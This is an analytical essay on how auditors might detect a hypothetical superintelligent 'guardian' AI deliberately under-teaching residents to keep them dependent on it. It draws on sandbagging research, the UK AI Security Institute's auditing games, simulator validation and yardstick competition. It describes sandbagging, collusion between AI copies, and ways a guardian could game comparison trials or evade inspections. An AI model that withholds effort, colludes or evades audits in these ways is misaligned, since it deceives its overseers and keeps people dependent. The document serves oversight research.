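No region that depends on the guardian has lost all its automated services, so nobody has data on how one would cope. Experts are also less able to judge this simulation than a pilot who has stalled a real aircraft is to judge a simulated stall, because nobody remembers a year without the guardian. Auditors can still check parts of the simulation, but each check leaves something out.

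Auditors can start by comparing a simulator's predictions with tests of real components. After the crash of flight 587, computer models indicated that one of the fittings that held the tail fin would have broken first, at about twice the certified limit. Investigators loaded three real fittings until they broke, and all three broke in the way and at about the force predicted. Another comparison exposed an error in the airline's simulator. Investigators pushed the rudder pedals in the simulator and in a real A300-600, with the controls set for ten different airspeeds, and found that the simulated control cables stretched more than the real ones. At 240 knots the pedals should have moved no further than 7.9 degrees, but the pilots who repeated the exercise in the simulator had moved them between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

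To check the simulator, auditors could run a hospital generator until its fuel is gone, or store treated water for a month and measure how much chlorine remains. They could do this without understanding how the guardian wrote the simulator. But parts that behave correctly alone may fail together. A simulator with 100 components has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and auditors could not test them all, let alone larger combinations. They also cannot run a controlled experiment on how a frightened population behaves.

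Past disasters show how whole regions behave. Auditors could choose ten, withhold the outcomes from the simulator's builders, and ask them for a range for each outcome that has a 90 per cent chance of containing it. For example, the builders might predict that between 30 and 50 per cent of homes had power again after two days. If the ranges are as reliable as the builders claim and the disasters are unrelated, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least eight of the ten will contain the true outcome. If each range has only a 60 per cent chance of being right, that chance falls to 17 per cent. Ten disasters are therefore enough to catch a bad simulator fairly often, but not to tell a good one from one that is slightly worse.

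The guardian has presumably read every published account of past disasters, so auditors would struggle to find test cases it hasn't seen. They could use unpublished records that exist only on paper, or ask it to predict future events. Before each winter, the guardian could give an outside witness its forecast of how the region would cope with a storm of a given strength. These forecasts would be more convincing than tests on the paper records, but auditors might wait decades for ten severe storms to check them against.

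A simulator that predicts past disasters well may still be wrong about how people who have depended on the guardian all their lives would cope with losing it. In most earlier blackouts, engineers already knew how to run the grid by hand and could call on neighbouring regions that still had power. Live drills provide some of the missing evidence, but only about the short, fairly safe failures that a region can stage.

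### Whether a second simulator would help

Auditors could also have another team build a second simulator and compare the results. Software engineers have tried a similar method, called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write programs that read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more.

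The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect joint failures on about 126 tests, a tenth as many.

Pairs of programs varied widely in how often they failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California failed on all of those tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test. The second program could have exposed the first one's errors only when their wrong answers differed. Another California program failed 260 times, but never on a test that any Virginia program failed. People who commission a second simulator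 cannot know in advance how often it will fail in the same cases as the first.

Some of the shared errors came from ordinary gaps in reasoning. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Similarly, two teams simulating a blackout could both forget that filling stations need electricity to pump fuel.

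Knight and Leveson studied one small problem, and most of their programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where lives depend on extremely low failure rates, because the failures would be too rare to count.

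Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because AI has made programs so much cheaper to write. The guardian's own simulators would probably share its mistakes, so a human team should build the second simulator from its own measurements. If both teams rely on the guardian's description of the grid, they will both copy any error in it. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which the same person wrote separate specifications in three different languages.

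Disagreement between two simulators is more informative than agreement, because it proves that at least one is wrong. Some safety systems already compare two programs in this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their results differ too much. In a Swedish railway system, signals turn red when two programs disagree. Auditors could similarly suspend an exercise when two simulators disagree, and then run a physical experiment on the point in dispute. If one simulator predicts that 10,000 homes can safely reconnect together and the other predicts 4,000, a trial on a few streets may show which one predicts the surge correctly.

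No such trial could settle a disagreement about how people will ration food in the ninth month. Trainees could practise under both predictions, which would at least discourage them from memorising one answer. A less realistic exercise may also be safer. After flight 587, the NTSB concluded that simple computer displays or simulators without motion might be better for teaching pilots about extreme positions, because they were less likely to give false information. For the ninth month, residents might learn more from arguing over a map and a list of remaining supplies than from a vivid simulation whose details nobody has been able to check.

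## Looking for withheld effort

Suppose auditors establish, with secure tests and simulators they have checked, that residents can do 65 of the region's 100 critical tasks. The guardian has passed the threshold of 60, but if it could have taught 90 tasks, it has still broken the effort standard. Testing residents cannot show how much more they might have learned, so the auditors have to look for withheld effort in other ways.

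### Why withheld teaching leaves little trace

An AI that hides an ability still has it, so the ability may appear when researchers ask the same question a thousand times in different words, examine the AI's internal calculations or retrain it. When the guardian teaches less well than it can, its student learns less than she might have. Auditors can't undo the course and teach her again. They also can't search the guardian for a better course, because it may never have written one. The guardian could still answer every question about power grids correctly, since it has no need to hide what it knows about them.

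Weak results in people also have many innocent causes. A trainee who fails to restart a pump may have slept badly, missed a lesson or disliked the subject. The guardian may have dropped an exercise because it was dangerous, or chosen a method that suits most people but not her. Her failure would look the same if the guardian had withheld effort.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a study of AI sandbagging, borrows a method that psychologists use to detect patients who fake memory loss. A patient who truly knows nothing will do as well as chance when forced to choose between answers. On 50 questions with two choices each, a guesser gets 15 or fewer right only about once in 300 tests, so somebody who scores 15 probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But a badly taught trainee is hiding nothing and would score about 25, as would someone who had never taken the course.

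The method is unreliable for AI too. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that, in a pilot study, small models instructed to underperform did not score below chance.

Comparing an AI's performance under different conditions can sometimes reveal sandbagging even when nobody knows its full ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that a high score would lead to the removal of some of the model's capabilities. A model that does worse when it sees the note is probably holding back.

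Auditors could try something similar with two matched regions. They would tell the guardian that residents of one region will take over their own power grid if they reach 80 tasks, and make no such promise about the other region. If residents of the first region then learned less, the guardian might be protecting its position. The test works only if the guardian believes the promise and doesn't realise it is being tested. It would also miss a guardian that holds back equally everywhere.

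### The auditing games

In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues reported a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A red team prepared five language models, three of them honest and two that underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a password. The password let the organisers prove that those two models had the missing ability. A blue team then had to identify which models were underperforming, without knowing how the red team had made any of them. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be honest.

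To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90 per cent to each sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to each honest model, and support its accusations with clear evidence. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different instructions and use probes, which are small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It assigned more than 90 per cent to all three honest models and only 25 per cent to one of the sandbaggers, which it recommended as the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning conditions, but its guesses were still worse than random.

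One of the honest models was a copy of the trusted weaker model, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look larger. The blue team had the original for comparison, but still put the probability that the copy was withholding effort at 95 per cent. The team expected more from the models it was auditing and became suspicious when they fell short. Auditors would expect extraordinary teaching from a superintelligence, so they could easily make the same mistake about a sincere guardian whose course was merely good.

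In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It took a single example of a stronger AI solving a test problem correctly, trained a suspect model on it, and measured how much the model's score rose. This exposed the sandbagger the team had recommended and helped the team clear one honest model. But the team withdrew its correct accusation against the other sandbagger because it ran out of time to try the method on the one test where that model underperformed. It finished with two correct out of five.

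The organisers later found that training on one example restored both sandbaggers' full performance. The second gained about 35 percentage points on the test that the blue team had not reached. Some honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted weaker model gained 10 on a reasoning test. A large gain is therefore some evidence of sandbagging, but honest models can also have ability that ordinary testing doesn't bring out.

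The games covered only ten models, including five simpler ones in a practice round, and one blue team at a time. That is too few to estimate how often auditors would catch a sandbagger. Every test had a clear right answer, unlike most teaching. Both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same original model, and the red team had trained them to underperform, so they had not decided to do it for reasons of their own. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, wrote in a commentary that this training may have made the models unrealistically hard to detect, since a real sandbagger might have to reason about when to hold back, which could give it away. The training may also have made full performance unrealistically easy to restore.

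### What researchers have tried since

A model's confession to sandbagging would be weak evidence, because models that were not trained to sandbag can also falsely confess. *Did you lie?* (2026) put yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models from the auditing games and to ordinary ones. An ordinary Llama model falsely admitted to 3 of 11 kinds of sandbagging, and a smaller one to 6 of 11.

An earlier method had looked more promising. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that small random changes to a model's parameters reliably exposed sandbagging, because they could raise a sandbagger's score. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after their games. With noise, a model's best score was on average 9.4 per cent above its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging and 3.8 per cent above on tasks where it was performing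 well, but the results overlapped too much to separate the two cases. So a method that works on one set of test models may fail on the next, and there is no superintelligence to test it on.

Human teams also can't repeat a blind game once they know the answers. *AuditBench* (2026) instead uses automated auditors, which can repeatedly examine a varied collection of models with hidden behaviours. Researchers can then compare methods systematically, though only on behaviours that people know how to build into a model.

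Patterns in the answers may be more useful to auditors of teaching. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a statistical model from human exams. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

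1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

With θ = 1 and *a* = 2, a candidate has a 98 per cent chance of answering an easy question (*b* = −1) correctly and a 12 per cent chance of answering a hard one (*b* = 2) correctly. The chance of failing the easy question and passing the hard one is therefore 0.02 × 0.12, or about 0.2 per cent. Many such reversals suggest that something other than ability is affecting the answers.

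Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious on a safety test, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on certain ones. Their check, which they had set to flag 10 per cent of ordinary models by mistake, flagged at least 80 per cent of the runs with selective caution. Detecting a change that affects every question equally requires an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. The models were exaggerating their caution, which isn't quite the same as hiding a skill.

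Auditors could use the same check on residents. Pupils of human teachers would show how hard each of the 100 tasks is to learn. If the guardian's pupils can keep an intensive care ward running but fail at simple tasks on the power grid, the auditors should examine the grid lessons closely. The guardian may have an innocent reason for holding back, such as protecting trainees from electrocution. If it weakened every lesson equally, its pupils would look only a little less able. An earlier estimate would not help if the guardian had held back from the start.

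### Why auditors cannot retrain the guardian

Retraining was the best remedy in the auditing games, but it requires enough access to change the model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, outside testing organisations do not always have that access even today. The guardian's auditors would need to alter a system that runs their hospitals and could refuse to be changed.

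Auditors would also lack good examples to train the guardian on. The blue team borrowed correct solutions from a stronger AI, but no stronger teacher than the guardian exists. Training it on the best human lessons might only teach it to teach like a human. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ideal examples may be impossible to produce for open-ended work such as research. They suggest reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, wherever people can judge the results reliably. For teaching, people would have to wait for pupils to take a course and a test before rewarding the guardian. Even then, they could reward only the best of the lessons it chose to try.

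Even successful retraining could do harm. In the games, two honest models lost about ten percentage points on a hacking test after the red team retrained them for other purposes. Retraining that made the guardian a better teacher but worse at guarding against pandemics would not be worth it. The guardian might also teach well during retraining and then withhold effort again afterwards, a possibility that Taylor and colleagues raise for present models.

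Auditors can retrain the pupils, however. Suppose 40 per cent of pupils can restart a pump after the guardian's course, and 85 per cent can after one more afternoon with a human engineer. The guardian evidently left out something that a human could teach in an afternoon. As in the auditing games, the gain does not prove bad faith, because honest courses have gaps too. But the extra teaching fixes the gap whatever the guardian's motive, and auditors can arrange it without access to the guardian.

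### Inspecting the lessons

Without retraining, auditors might read the guardian's teaching modules and look for weak ones. Suppose the guardian has weakened 1 per cent of a very large number of modules and the auditors pick *n* of them unpredictably. If they recognise a weak module with probability *q*, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01*q*)ⁿ.

With 300 inspections, auditors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one weak module if they always recognise one (*q* = 1). If they recognise only one in twenty (*q* = 0.05), the chance falls to 14 per cent, and they would need about 6,000 inspections to bring it back to 95 per cent.

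The true value of *q* may be lower than one in twenty. A weak module need not contain anything false, so inspectors have to notice that a better one was possible, which is hard because the guardian knows far more about teaching than they do. Planted faults can give an estimate of *q*, but only for weaknesses that human teachers know how to create.

More inspections help only if each has an independent chance of success. Suppose there are twenty kinds of weakness, and the inspectors always recognise one kind and never the other nineteen. If the guardian picks one kind at random and uses it throughout, 300 inspections have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding anything, and adding more could never raise that chance above 5 per cent.

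Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a general version of this argument. A wine taster can't mark a student down for confusing two wines that the taster can't tell apart. A student with a coarser palate than the taster's will eventually confuse two wines that the taster can distinguish. But a student with a finer palate, who knows what the taster can distinguish, can answer as though she had the taster's palate. Mahran proves that, under certain conditions, tests can show that an AI draws at least certain distinctions but can never show that it draws no others. Questioning the AI harder does not remove this limit, although a sharper judge can. The proof concerns the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for every skill but not sufficient.

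The inspectors would also get no warning of their weakness, because their passes would look exactly like those of an adequate judge. As with AI checkers, adding inspectors helps only if the new ones notice what the existing team misses.

False alarms make things worse. If inspectors with *q* = 0.05 also wrongly flag 2 per cent of sound modules, 300 inspections produce on average about six false alarms and 0.15 correct findings, so only about one accusation in forty would be right. The guardian could truthfully deny the other 39, and the public might soon stop listening to the auditors.

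### Comparison trials

Auditors can test what people learn from different courses instead of judging the lessons by eye. They could recruit 60 classes of volunteers and randomly assign 20 to the guardian's course, 20 to one designed by human teachers, and 20 to one designed by a separately built AI. Each course would get the same number of hours. Afterwards, examiners who do not know which course a class took would count how many of the 100 tasks its members can do between them.

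In an invented trial, the results might be as follows.

| Course | Average number of tasks learned |
|---|---|
| The guardian's | 65 |
| Human teachers' | 40 |
| Separate AI's | 72 |

Because auditors assign the classes at random, differences in talent or motivation should roughly even out. If class results have a standard deviation of 8 tasks, the difference between two averages of 20 classes has a standard error of 8 × √(2/20), or about 2.5. The gap of 7 between the guardian and the separate AI is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. With only five classes on each course, the standard error would be about 5, and a gap of 7 would be weak evidence.

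The trial shows that volunteers could have learned at least 72 tasks in the time available, so the guardian fell at least 7 short. It does not reveal the true figure of 90, because the best of the three results is only a lower bound on what was attainable. Had the rival managed only 60, the best result would have been the guardian's own 65, and the trial would have shown no shortfall even though the guardian was 25 tasks short of what was attainable.

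The guardian may also lose for innocent reasons. Its course may be slower because it spends more time on safety or aims at skills that last. A second test a year later would help settle this, since a rival that crams its pupils may have lost its lead by then. Auditors can also give the guardian the winning course and ask it to do at least as well. A sincere guardian would probably comply, as would a hostile one that wants to avoid suspicion, and residents would gain seven tasks. As in the auditing games, it may be easier to recover some of the withheld effort than to prove that the guardian withheld any.

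The guardian could interfere with the trial by telling volunteers that the rival courses are a waste of time, or by supplying the rivals with unreliable pumps to practise on. It could also teach its own trial classes unusually well, but if they reached 85 tasks while comparable classes outside the trial stayed at 65, the auditors would know that it was capable of 85. To hide its ability, the guardian would have to teach both groups equally badly and risk losing to a rival.

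Trials also burden volunteers, some of whom will spend hundreds of hours on the worst course. Auditors can reduce this burden by comparing single modules, such as a week on disinfecting water, and offering everyone the best version afterwards. But short trials cannot show whether the guardian holds back over years, for instance by never connecting what residents learn in different modules.

### Yardstick competition

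Economists have studied a similar problem with monopolies. A regulator often can't tell how cheaply a company could operate, and a company that just recovers its costs has little reason to reduce them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing the price a company receives on the costs of other, identical companies. Suppose three hospitals treat broken hips, and a regulator pays each one the average cost per patient at the other two. A hospital that cuts its own cost by 1,000 euros per patient still receives the same price, so it keeps the 1,000 euros.

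In Shleifer's model, each company then chooses the level of cost reduction that is best for society. The scheme can also adjust for differences between companies that the regulator can observe, such as the age of a hospital's patients. He compares it with how Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals according to groups of related diagnoses.

Just as the regulator does not need to know the lowest possible cost, auditors of teaching would not need to know the highest possible result. A region could divide its classes among five AI teachers and reward each with extra computing time according to how far its pupils exceed the average of the other teachers' pupils. If all five teach 65 tasks, none earns a reward. If one raises its result to 75, it earns a reward for 10 tasks and the others each incur a penalty for 2.5, which gives them a reason to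 catch up. Competition could push them all towards 90 if they care about the reward.

But the five rewards always add up to zero, so the teachers as a group gain nothing by teaching 90 tasks rather than 65. If they collude to stop at 65, the auditors lose the information that the scheme relies on and see five matching results that seem to confirm that 65 is the limit.

Human companies find such agreements hard to keep because each can profit by secretly breaking them. Copies of one AI might not have this difficulty, since each could hold back without communicating, expecting the others to reason the same way. Isolation may also be unreliable, as OpenAI agents showed in July 2026 when they found a way to communicate. AIs from different developers would be better competitors, but they too may prefer that people remain dependent on AI.

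Human teachers are unlikely to join such an agreement and have their own reasons to do well. If their classes reach 40 tasks, no group of AIs can teach fewer without looking worse than the humans. The AIs could still collude over a wide range, between 40 and 90. The minimum would rise if human teachers improved, so a region that spends money on training them gets better evidence about the guardian as well as better teachers.

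### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the guardian passes everything the auditors have tried. How much this should reassure people depends on how often a guardian that withheld effort would have passed too. If people start with a 20 per cent suspicion that the guardian is withholding, and 95 per cent of sincere guardians and 90 per cent of withholding ones would pass, then Bayes' rule gives

0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.19.

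A pass lowers the suspicion by only one percentage point. If only 10 per cent of withholding guardians would pass the test, the same calculation gives 0.03.

| Withholding guardians that pass | Suspicion before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 19% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 3% | 82% |

Repeating the weak test is a poor substitute for a strong one. If the repeats were independent, ten passes would lower the suspicion to about 13 per cent, and it would take about 42 to match one pass on the strong test. But the repeats are unlikely to be independent, because a guardian that can pass once can usually pass again. Without independence, the suspicion stays near 19 per cent however many times the guardian passes.

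Nobody knows the true pass rates. Measuring them would require many superintelligences, some sincere and some not, and a reliable way to tell which were which. The auditing games are the nearest available evidence, and in their first phase the only model the blue team recommended was a sandbagger. Five models are far too few to support a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that guardians that withhold effort would usually fail.

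The starting figure of 20 per cent is also a guess. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that the AI Security Institute looked for overt signs of sandbagging in its past test runs and found none, though some models seemed aware that they were being tested. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites other research that found some leading models strategically underperforming without being told to. Neither finding is much evidence of how a superintelligence with its own reasons to keep people dependent would behave.

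People who start out more suspicious need a stronger test. Someone who starts with a suspicion of 50 per cent will still have one of nearly 10 per cent after the system passes the strong test, and that may be too high when millions of lives depend on the training.
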